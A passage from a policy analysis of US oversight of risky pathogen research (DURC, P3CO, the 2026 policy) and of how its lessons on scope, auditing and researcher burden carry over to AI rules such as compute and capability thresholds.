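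Some universities chose to review all their research on pathogens, including agents that weren't on the list. Their records would be a good test of the narrow-scope explanation, because many flagged projects on unlisted agents would mean the list missed a lot. The NSABB reported these wider reviews and the extra work they required, but its finding doesn't include the number of projects they flagged. Research without federal funding is even harder to count. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023), it is difficult to know how much of it would come under the rules if they applied.

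Investigators may have failed to report projects that the rules covered, even if they were not trying to hide anything. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) covers P3CO review, under which agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. HHS had no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to refer a proposal, and HHS could not be sure that it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO concluded that the framework did not fully meet GAO's tests of effective oversight, which include technical expertise, independence and openness.

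The DURC definition used the same words and also left them undefined until 2024, so the criticism probably applies to both systems. The NSABB asked for ways to make sure that investigators and institutions were carrying out their duties effectively, which suggests that the existing ways of doing so were not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023) drew three themes from the two evaluations: clearer language about what needs review, more openness, and extending oversight to privately funded research.

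Neither evaluation identifies specific research that investigators failed to report. GAO found a gap that could cause cases to be missed, but it did not look for such cases. Its 2026 audit likewise described the procedures at HHS agencies without checking whether officials followed them.

Finally, researchers may have redesigned projects before anyone could count them. When an NIAID committee decides that a proposal needs P3CO review, the applicants can proceed with the review, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. A project changed at this point isn't counted among the four in the official total, even though oversight has made it safer. Some redesign happens earlier and for other reasons. Keim told the senators that when scientists add a new property to a microbe, they prefer to start with a weakened one. This is a long-standing laboratory safety practice, so it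 shouldn't be credited to DURC review.

All four explanations can be partly true, but they have different implications. If dangerous work is rare, abolishing review would do little harm. If researchers redesign projects because they expect a review, abolishing it would bring the danger back, though the counts might look the same in both cases. Better evidence could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it |
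| --- | --- |
| Dangerous work is rare | Independent experts recheck a random sample of unflagged projects, whatever the agent, and find almost nothing |
| The scope was too narrow | The experts find dangerous projects, mostly outside the rules |
| Investigators did not report | The experts find dangerous projects that the rules did cover |
| Researchers redesigned projects first | Early drafts are riskier than the versions that reached reviewers |

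NIAID could partly test the last of these by publishing how many applicants changed or removed work after its committee raised the possibility of P3CO review. That count would not include ideas that researchers dropped before writing a proposal.

### The same count in two different worlds

An example with invented numbers shows how little the count of flagged projects reveals. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 projects are dangerous, the rules cover three of those 10, and review catches 80% of the dangerous projects that the rules cover. On average, review catches 2.4 of the dangerous projects and misses the other 7.6, which are false negatives.

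Now suppose that only three of the 10,000 projects are dangerous, and that the rules cover all three. Review still catches 80%, so it again finds 2.4 but misses only 0.6. An official who sees only the number of flagged projects cannot distinguish the two cases, although the first has nearly 13 times as many missed projects.

One way to find out is to take a random quarter of the unflagged projects and have experts examine them closely.

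| | 10 dangerous, 3 covered | 3 dangerous, all covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous projects that review finds | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous projects that it misses | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Missed projects in a random quarter of the unflagged ones | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| Chance that the quarter contains at least one | 89% | 14% |

If the experts found even one missed project, the first world would become much more likely, and if they found none, the second would. They would have to read about 2,500 projects to learn this, and they would make some mistakes. If they recognised only 80% of the missed projects they read, they would find about 1.5 in the first world instead of 1.9.

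Waiting for a disaster is a much worse test. Suppose each missed project has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Over ten years, with the same numbers each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 7% in the first world and 0.6% in the second, so a decade without one is likely in either. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from research making pathogens more dangerous, and neither did seven of the eight experts it interviewed. The eighth thought such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". Even if the seven are right, the lack of a confirmed outbreak is weak evidence about how many dangerous projects reviewers missed.

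### The power to audit

The 2026 U.S. policy makes an audit of this kind possible. Each year, the new independent review body can audit a random selection of up to 25% of negative attestations, which are researchers' written statements that their projects do not fall under the rules. Funding agencies must also check the attestations on all proposals they are considering, so the audit is a second check on answers an agency has already accepted.

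What the auditors look for matters as much as how many projects they examine. The policy describes the audit as a check on compliance. In the first invented world, seven of the 7.6 missed projects are outside the rules, so the researchers who said that the rules did not apply to them were right. Auditors who checked only for compliance would expect to find 0.15 violations in either world, so the result would not help them tell which one they were in.

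Under the old list of 15 agents, a compliance audit would have missed a dangerous project on an unlisted virus, because the project broke no rules. The 2026 definition covers any biological agent, so such a project now breaks the rules if its investigator attests that it is harmless, and an audit can catch it. But the review body "may" audit and doesn't have to, and 25% is the maximum. If it examined 5% of the unflagged projects, its sample would have only a 32% chance of including a missed one, even in the scenario with 7.6 of them. The body must report publicly each year on its recommendations to funding agencies, but the policy does not explicitly require it to publish its audit findings.

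New counts of flagged projects will be hard to compare with old ones. Researchers can lose eligibility for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years if they deliberately make a false attestation, or if they fail to recognise and report dangerous work that turns up unexpectedly. This gives them a reason to flag anything doubtful. But the government no longer funds projects that meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, so researchers also have a reason to argue that their projects don't meet it. The count could therefore rise or fall after 2026 without any change in how much dangerous research scientists propose.

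### What a count would mean in AI

Nobody knows what share of AI projects is hazardous. In biology, NIH could at least count the projects that used one of the 15 agents. AI has no such list, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to count papers, released models or training runs. If a review of AI research flagged very little, the same four explanations would be possible, with even less evidence for choosing between them.

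A high count would be no easier to interpret. Suppose a committee reviews 10,000 AI projects, 10 of which are dangerous. It flags eight of the 10 and 5% of the harmless projects, for a total of about 508. Nearly every flag is a false alarm, and the committee has missed two dangerous projects. Now suppose that 600 are dangerous, and that the committee flags 480 of them and 0.3% of the harmless projects. The total is again about 508, but this time nearly every flag is right and the committee has missed 120 dangerous projects. The criteria that Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted from biology fit almost any project, so they would produce an even higher count, which would mean nothing. Counts from existing ethics reviews of AI papers need the same caution.

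Experts could quickly tell these two cases apart by rechecking some of the flagged projects. In a random 50, they would expect to find about one dangerous project in the first case and 47 in the second. They would still need to sample the unflagged projects to find out what the committee missed, but the sample could be smaller than in biology if hazardous AI work turned out to be common. If the committee had missed 120 projects, a random 500 of the unflagged ones would contain about six. If it had missed only two, the same sample would most likely contain none. AI reviewers who started with a modest audit of both groups would therefore learn fairly soon whether they needed a bigger one.

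The auditors would also need a way to recognise a dangerous project. If they used the committee's criteria, they would tend to repeat its mistakes. AI has an advantage over biology here, because researchers can often test a finished system on isolated computers. To find out whether an altered virus spreads as feared, someone has to make it, which creates the danger. Auditors could take a random sample of AI projects that researchers had marked as harmless and test what the finished systems could do.

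This would work well for the invented system that finds security flaws and writes attacks, since the auditors could run it to see whether it does. It would work less well for the cheap adaptation technique, since a test would confirm only that the technique cuts costs.

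## Lists of dangerous agents, and what would replace them in AI

Experts who recheck unflagged biology projects should start with those that used none of the 15 listed agents, because the DURC policies did not require anyone to examine those projects.

A list is easy to apply. Scientists know which microbes they work with, so they can tell in seconds whether their research involves a listed agent, which is the first question of DURC review. A university administrator or federal auditor can check the answer almost as quickly, and nobody has to predict how an experiment will turn out. A list also makes it fairer to punish people who break the rule, because they could easily tell that it applied to them.

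A list names microbes, but the danger comes from what a microbe can do. *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026) argues that biology changes faster than regulators' categories, since a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property. Such changes open gaps over time, but this list had gaps from the start. The definition of DURC covers threats to crops, yet none of the 15 agents causes a crop disease, even though the United States and Russia both studied crop-killing microbes, such as wheat fungi, for their biological weapons programmes in the 20th century (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

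### Three cases outside the list

In 2001, Australian scientists working on a contraceptive vaccine to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill mice vaccinated against the disease. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and other scientists worried about what someone might learn from the paper. The US had no DURC policy at the time. If the 2012 policy had existed and applied to the team, it would have excluded the project from review at the first step because mousepox was not on its list.

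Dropping the list would have helped, but only once the results were in. The team did not expect this result, so a reviewer who read the proposal would probably have let it through. But the 2012 policy also covered effects that a project actually produced, so without a list, those results could have led to a review.

The second case is a 2018 paper by researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada, who had reconstructed the horsepox virus. Horsepox is another relative of smallpox, and scientists believed it was extinct in nature. Critics feared that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. Reconstructing an extinct agent was one of the seven effects, but only if the agent was listed, and horsepox wasn't. The dual-use committee at *PLOS ONE* considered the paper before the journal published it.

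These two cases, often cited against lists, are weaker evidence than they look, because US funding rules would not have applied to either team even if both viruses had been on the list. One team was Australian, and the other was Canadian and had money from a private company.

A Boston University experiment is better evidence. In October 2022, its researchers posted a paper about an altered version of the virus that causes COVID-19. The university said that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. An official at NIAID, which had funded some of the group's research, said the agency would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. DURC review did not apply because the virus wasn't one of the 15 agents. Adding it to the list would have sent the project to the university's review entity, whoever paid for the work, but that entity might still have cleared it. In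 mice, the altered virus was deadlier than the Omicron variant but less deadly than the original strain, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about which comparison mattered.

### From 15 agents to any agent

The NSABB's draft report of January 2023 concluded that lists adapt less well than other approaches (finding 10). The history of the 15 agents supports this. The government chose them in 2012 and did not revise the list until 2024, although a coronavirus pandemic began in between. Wolinetz told senators in 2024 that oversight needs to be flexible because policy seldom moves as quickly as science.

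But a rule without a list can also be too narrow. P3CO review depended on a pathogen's expected properties, including whether it would probably be highly virulent. In 2022 the NSABB was considering a proposal to extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. COVID-19 has a low fatality rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out, but it devastated the world because it was so contagious. The P3CO rules had described the wrong danger, or at least only part of it.

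The 2024 policy was a compromise. It sent more studies to review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to a *Science* article excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It replaced a short list with "broad categories into which more pathogens might fall", according to the *New York Times*, quoted in ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). These categories mostly relied on existing official classifications, such as the select agents, so a researcher could still look up a microbe.

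Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had long criticised the government's oversight as too weak. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller that it was a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance. Nobody found out how well the policy's categories worked, because NIH withdrew its instructions the day after they took effect.

The U.S. Government describes its 2026 policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The policy now applies to any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living organism, spoil things like food and equipment, or damage natural resources. It covers a project if the work might lead to one of the seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly.

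Much now depends on that last condition, even for harmless projects. Some viruses infect only bacteria, and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Suppose a team wants to modify one of these viruses to kill a wider range of harmful bacteria. Under the 2012 policy, review would have ended at once because the virus wasn't listed. Under the 2026 policy, the virus seems to count as a biological agent, since bacteria are living organisms, and changing its host range is one of the seven outcomes. Only the condition about consequences excludes the project. Most experts would probably agree that it does, but the investigator now has to make that judgement and sign it.

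Other projects are harder to judge. Federal funding can depend on whether a project carries a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes or only "could potentially" lead to one, but the policy doesn't define "substantial risk". Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the potential benefits for medicine against the harm, so two experts who agree about the biology could still classify a project differently.

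### The price of dropping the list

Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, was less happy with this policy than with the previous one. He said that the ways officials could carry it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the opening of a *Science* report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the full report, includes her more practical objection that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The mousepox study, for example, produced a result that its researchers hadn't predicted.

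Lipsitch's criticism carries more weight than Gronvall's because he wants strict rules. Gronvall's claim about the government's intentions is hard to test, but vague rules can discourage research whether or not the government meant them to.

The executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 provides some evidence of what happens when officials apply broad wording. Several experts at the time called it vague and overly broad and warned that it could curtail studies with little risk and large potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. NIH then suspended 40 projects it had identified as dangerous gain-of-function research. About half involved tuberculosis, Huxiu reports. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies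 people produce against deadly viruses and did not work directly with a pathogen. All 40 remained on hold after the 2026 policy came out, and NIH has since suspended at least a few more.

The bacterium that causes tuberculosis was not one of the 15 agents, so the old filter would have excluded the tuberculosis work from review at the first step. NIH probably suspended so much of it partly because researchers often study how the bacterium resists drugs, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Some of those suspensions may be defensible, since a strain that no drug could treat would be a serious threat. Suspending the antibody studies is harder to justify. But NIH made these decisions before the government had written a detailed policy, so the new review body may be more careful.

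The government has replied to some of the criticism. The Department of Health and Human Services welcomed the policy, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and the policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work. This is a good answer to the old complaint that agencies had a conflict of interest, but it doesn't help an investigator decide, before applying for a grant, whether a project falls under the policy. Researchers have to rely on guidance from the funding agencies for that, and the White House has the final say over how each agency carries out the policy.

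The 2026 policy covers more research than the DURC policies did, and it refuses funding where they usually asked for a plan. People can tolerate a vague rule if the worst result is a meeting with a committee. If scientists abandon useful work after 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the lack of a list of agents or the harsher consequences. An AI policy that copies the broad wording could at least keep the consequences mild until reviewers have learned to apply it.

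### Four ways to define scope in AI

AI research has no equivalent of a microbe that can be checked against a list of dangerous agents. Rules for AI could instead specify research topics, the amount of computing used to train a model, the finished model's abilities, or the harm that people want to prevent.

| What the rule names | Who can apply it | How early | How it goes out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
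| Research topics | Any researcher | When planning a project | New topics appear, and researchers describe old ones differently |
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Before training | Developers learn to do more with less computing |
| Abilities | Someone with the model and good tests | During or after training | Tests become too easy, and new dangers appear |
| Harmful outcomes | Anyone, though they may disagree | At any time | Slowly |

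In AI, the closest equivalent to the list of 15 agents would be a list of topics. It might include systems that find security flaws and write attacks, which would cover the invented hacking paper but not the hospital translation paper. But a topic is much harder to define than a virus. A laboratory can establish which virus is in a sample, whereas the hacking paper could truthfully describe its system as a tool for testing software. To cover the cheap technique for adapting models, the list would need a topic such as "more efficient training", which would also cover a large part of the field.

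California may soon try something like this for a single topic. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor "without human input". If that phrase is taken literally, a company could have an employee approve each step and argue that the cap doesn't apply. If the phrase were removed, the cap might cover any company that uses AI to help write its training code. The announcement doesn't specify how much human input would be enough.

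### The 10^26 threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A foundation model trained with more than this is a "frontier model", according to the California Department of Technology. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. A developer with a frontier model has further duties if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

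Like the list of agents, this threshold is easy to apply. A company has to budget for computing before it trains a model, so it knows in advance whether the law will cover the result. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the two numbers give the law a clear and narrow scope, at least for now. The law also requires the department to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that developers can easily apply early on and outsiders can verify.

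When the law was new, people expected it to cover too much over time. The law firm Orrick predicted in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross the threshold as computing technology and investment advanced, bringing more developers under the law.

The opposite problem appeared in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Many had taken considerably fewer operations, and the figures included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. So some of the most capable models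 in the world fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

The threshold may well still cover Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded it, and a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But a model below the threshold isn't a frontier model, whatever it can do, and a new company that trained only such models would not be a frontier developer.

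The threshold became outdated because developers found ways to get the same ability from less computing. Nesov guessed that new methods available in 2026 cut the computing needed by about two thirds. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations to gain a dangerous ability. After one such improvement, a developer could reach the same ability with 10^26 operations, and the law would no longer cover the model, because it applies only above that number. If methods improved this much every year, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover such a model again, but only for about two years.

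A tenfold cut in the threshold, to 10^25 FLOPs, is already under discussion. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 that it could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since the gap is less than tenfold for most of the 2026 Claude models. Sacks may still be right about small developers, depending on what the rules would require of them.

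The disclosure also casts doubt on how well outsiders can verify training compute. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After reading Anthropic's figures, he concluded that some of the models had probably taken less than 10^26. If California's officials had relied on estimates like his, they would have thought the threshold was working. On June 1, 2026, six months before the disclosure, the department stopped accepting public comments for its first review. It must send its recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

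A list of dangerous microbes goes out of date mostly by omitting agents that should be on it. Anthrax is still as dangerous as it was in 2012, so nobody needed to remove it. A compute threshold can also cover models it shouldn't, because a wasteful developer may cross it with a mediocre model, and it can miss an excellent model that an efficient developer trained with less compute.

A compute threshold is also a poor way to choose which research to review, because it can identify large training runs but not the many projects that make existing models more dangerous. All three invented papers, including the one on the hacking system, would be exempt unless the researchers had trained an enormous model of their own. Even someone who adapted an existing frontier model would not become a frontier developer under California's definition, which depends on how much computing that person has used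 or intends to use.

### Measuring what a model can do

Some researchers want a number more closely tied to ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

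Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a great deal in how much they would help an attacker.

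Capability thresholds deal with the danger more directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers can test for this by asking novices to attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often they succeed.

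This would have caught the efficient Claude models if they had the abilities in question, however little computing they took. But nobody can run the test on a model that doesn't exist yet, so a researcher planning a project can't know whether the finished model will cross the threshold. The test also needs a model, money and expertise, and most university committees would have to rely on someone else for at least one of these.

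A set of capability thresholds is also a list, of abilities instead of agents, so it can leave out a danger that nobody has thought of. Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without AI, and that a model needs extra safeguards if it raises the success rate by 25 percentage points over existing tools. A company releases three models in turn, and the success rate rises to 30%, then 50%, then 70%. Each model adds only 20 points to the rate with the tools that existed before it, so none crosses the threshold, even though novices are now seven times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. If the company had compared every model with no AI at all, the second would have crossed it.

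The invented test for the hacking paper, whether a project makes serious harm noticeably easier than existing tools do, has the same weakness. It is fair to a researcher who adds very little to those tools, but it should come with a separate check on how far the whole field has moved.

### Describing the harm instead

The last option is to describe the harm and let people work out which projects might cause it, as the 2026 biology policy largely does. California's AI law also describes risks by their harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it requires large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A description like this will take a long time to go out of date, because 50 deaths will be just as bad in ten years, and it covers dangers that nobody has thought of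 yet.

The numbers make it look more precise than it is, because a reviewer has to guess whether a project might lead to a disaster, which is harder than counting deaths after one. An AI researcher would have to predict what strangers will do with software, whereas a biologist has to predict only how a familiar microbe will change. Reviewers could probably agree that the hacking system might cause $1 billion in damage and that the hospital translation system would not. They would have little basis for deciding about the cheap adaptation technique. If an unclear answer could cost someone five years of funding, many researchers would avoid similar work, and AI could easily have suspensions like those in tuberculosis research.

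California uses compute and revenue to determine which companies are covered, and only those companies have to consider the outcome. An earlier version of the bill combined the approaches more fully. It used compute and revenue to determine which developers were covered, then required them to disclose when their models exceeded capability thresholds, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

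This arrangement is better than biology's three-step filter, provided that the first threshold is low. If that threshold is 10^25 and crossing it only triggers a set of tests, the developer of a harmless model spends some time and money on them, and a dangerous model doesn't avoid testing just because it was trained efficiently. Sacks's objection then comes down to how much the tests cost, which governments could find out by trying them with a few small companies first.

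So AI partly escapes the trade-off between clarity and coverage, but only for finished models and only by deciding later. That doesn't help with research such as the adaptation technique, which has no training run to measure and no dangerous ability of its own to test. Only a topic list or a description of harm could bring it into scope. The topic list would cover much of the field, and the description would leave reviewers unsure what to include, which is roughly the choice that biology faced.

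## What review costs researchers, and how they respond

Vague rules take up researchers' time even when reviewers flag nothing. Universities and scientific societies have complained that dual-use review creates paperwork, delays projects, leaves people unsure which projects it covers, and restricts or stigmatises legitimate work. They often treat these complaints as one, but the remedies differ. For example, hiring more staff might shorten delays, but it would do little for a scientist whose field the government has called dangerous.

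### The people who ran the reviews

In March and April 2024, researchers surveyed biosafety and biosecurity professionals, who run this kind of review at universities, companies and government laboratories. They contacted 1,096 people, and 541 answered at least some of the questions. The researchers left out 21 who worked abroad, which left 520 in the United States. The government had not yet published its 2024 policy, so these people were judging the older rules. They used five-point scales:

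| Question about the DURC policy | Meaning of 1 and 5 | Academic | Government | Commercial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How difficult is it to administer? | Extremely easy, extremely difficult | 2.96 | 2.61 | 2.80 |
| How does it affect research? | Extremely negative, extremely positive | 3.00 | 3.57 | 3.42 |
| How good is the financial support for it? | Poor, excellent | 2.13 | 2.77 | 2.25 |

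On average, academic respondents rated the policy's effect on research as exactly neutral, and their answers were close together, so the average does not hide a split between strong supporters and strong opponents. But about 240 people rated the effect, and only 126 respondents said that their workplace did research subject to the policy. Many of the others may have chosen the middle of the scale because their workplace did no research that the policy covered.

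Funding was a clearer grievance. Academic respondents rated financial support for DURC review at 2.13, compared with 2.87 for the select agent regulations, which are binding law. Respondents overall were also lukewarm about the benefits, rating effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.80 for the DURC policy and 2.65 for the P3CO rules.

Even so, many institutions did more than the policy required. About 52% of academic respondents said their workplace reviewed experiments the policy didn't cover, compared with 27% in for-profit firms. Staffing probably explains some of this. At institutions with one biosafety professional, 20% of respondents reported these extra reviews, compared with 66% at institutions with four.

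All these answers come from administrators of the rules, who may not know how much of a burden review is for scientists.

*Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) analyses a different survey, using responses from 127 people at one American research university, collected in early 2022. All of them worked in laboratories that altered DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses, but mostly low-risk ones, so few are likely to have had a project under the DURC policies. One group of 33 rated how much of a burden it would be to deal with the risk that someone might misuse their results. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.39 at the design stage of a project, 2.64 during data collection and 3.29 during writing and publication. The group was small, but the pattern makes sense, because a scientist can change a plan in an afternoon, while changing a finished paper may mean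 giving up results that took years to get. Late review seems to be the most burdensome kind for researchers, and the bird flu papers showed that it also gives the government few good choices.

### Paperwork and staff time

The 2024 policy would have added a good deal of paperwork. According to *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025), universities had to confirm to NIH that their committee had reviewed a project, report whether it fell into Category 1, Category 2, or neither, and supply an assessment of its risks and benefits. Projects in either category also needed a risk mitigation plan. Universities then had to report yearly on Category 1 research and twice a year on Category 2 research, and submit an annual assurance that they were complying.

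West worked for the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of more than 200 research universities and medical centres, and Bohn was president of the American Biological Safety Association. They expected that committees would have to look at substantially more projects, and suggested that universities survey their scientists to estimate the workload. NIH withdrew its instructions after one day, so nobody could compare those estimates with the hours staff actually spent.

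*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a workshop in October 2024, before the policy took effect, at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists discussed it for two days. One participant asked whether the policy would make anyone safer and said, "I want to see a benefit for all this paperwork." Another did not know whether the university would have to review again about 200 projects it had already approved. Several objected that the government was giving institutions more work without more money.

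Most participants nevertheless supported the policy's aims. One who had served on an intelligence panel told the others that the risk was real but very hard to explain without classified information. If so, biosafety officers have little they can tell sceptical scientists about why the forms are necessary. Participants asked for real cases that had led to the policy. Twelve years earlier, Inglesby had similarly asked for an anonymised account of NIAID's ten flagged projects.

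### Delay and lost research

COGR's *Response to Request for Information on Potential Changes to the Policies* (2023) makes the strongest prediction about delay. The government was considering extending review from the 15 agents to any pathogen. COGR warned that this would delay important projects and might lead some institutions to cut back or stop research on microbes. It was most worried about smaller universities without their own specialists.

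This forecast came from an association whose job includes keeping administrative costs down, and the 2024 policy was narrower than the proposal. But the 2026 policy applies to any biological agent, so in a few years someone could check whether universities have given up this research.

Others thought some delay was worth accepting. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, responded to the same request with *Potential Changes to Policies for Oversight DURC P3CO* (2023). MITRE acknowledged that the new policy could slow research, but considered the risks of weak policies "too great to ignore".

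The best measurement of lost research concerns the select agent regulations. Congress tightened these in 2001 and 2002, after someone sent anthrax through the post. Researchers later compared how many scientific papers each million dollars of US funding had produced before and after the change. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover, as a comparison. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the figures:

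| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before | After | Rise in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Discover's news item *Study* reported that a paper on anthrax had become five or six times as expensive. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since papers on *Klebsiella* became more expensive too. After allowing for this, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse warns that regulation alone cannot explain the rise. Funding for anthrax research also rose sharply after the attacks, and a new laboratory or a vaccine programme may produce few papers for its cost. Still, the scientists who spoke to Casman, one of the researchers, "all complained of the paperwork". The researchers also found that turnover increased in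 select agent research, with no similar change among those who studied *Klebsiella*.

DURC review probably burdened researchers much less. It had no FBI checks or locked laboratories of its own, and it affected few projects. Suppose review had halved the number of papers from NIAID's ten flagged projects, which were 2.6% of its outside grants and contracts. If those projects were otherwise typical, the total number of papers from those grants and contracts would have fallen by only 1.3%. That drop would be too small to notice in publication statistics, even though the effect on the ten teams would be large. The 1.3% also excludes any research that scientists dropped to avoid review.

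### Not knowing which projects count

COGR wanted to keep the list of 15 agents because the list was clear, but reported that institutions already struggled to decide whether work with a listed agent was "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of the seven effects. It asked the government to replace "non-trivial likelihood", part of the proposed definition, with something closer to a number.

The administrators' survey also suggests confusion. Fifty respondents did not know whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy. Another 64, from at least 49 institutions, said theirs did experiments that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, yet the government had received only three proposals for P3CO review by January 2023. Some of the 49 institutions may have used private money, which P3CO did not cover, or interpreted the definition more broadly than federal officials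 did. Federal agencies may instead have missed most of this research. The survey data can't show which explanation is right.

Participants at the workshop were unsure how to read the 2024 policy. One of the nine effects it lists is altering the range of hosts that an agent can infect. One participant said that scientists on campus did this "all the time" with fairly low-risk organisms, including the bacterium *E. coli*. Another thought officials probably meant changes that would help an organism infect humans, but admitted that the policy did not say so. Lipsitch had found the policy much clearer than the old guidance, but he did not have to tell individual scientists whether to fill in a form.

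### Stigma and lost freedom

Scientists may also object to what a label implies about them. After the 2026 policy was released, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) complained that research that had followed all the safety, security and ethical rules might now count as "dangerous". It supported robust oversight but thought banning whole areas of research would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The U.S. Government says the policy is not meant to impede research or publication and will streamline oversight.

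A year earlier, ASM (2025) had written to the director of NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, including the American Society for Virology. The letter warned that suspending dozens of grants could drive researchers out of their fields. NIH had stopped tuberculosis experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years. The letter also quoted a researcher who had told the *Washington Post*, "We live with the viruses every day", and had added that nobody would want their staff or students to catch one.

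DURC review was mainly about outsiders who might misuse the results. A scientist's own fear of infection and forty years without an accident are a good answer to anyone who thinks virologists are careless, but the fear does nothing to stop those outsiders, and the accident record is weak evidence about misuse.

Better evidence on stigma comes from an unrelated controversy. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 scientists and surveyed 82 whose NIH grants had been publicly attacked by critics as a waste of money. NIH defended every grant and withdrew no funding. Even so, about half of the scientists said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs.

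These scientists faced hostile politicians, which is much worse than meeting with a university committee, and Kempner relied on their self-reports. But if public criticism alone had this effect, a policy of labeling research dangerous and refusing to fund it could easily do the same. Careful wording is a particular problem for dual-use review because reviewers often start with the researcher's own description of the project.

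### Was the trouble strictness or vagueness?

The organisations that complained most loudly say they want clearer rules. COGR asked for decision trees, training and an office that universities could call with questions. ASM offered to help the administration write a clear and detailed process. In September 2026, Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were collecting comments on a draft paper about guidance on carrying out the new policy, according to Pandora Report (2026).

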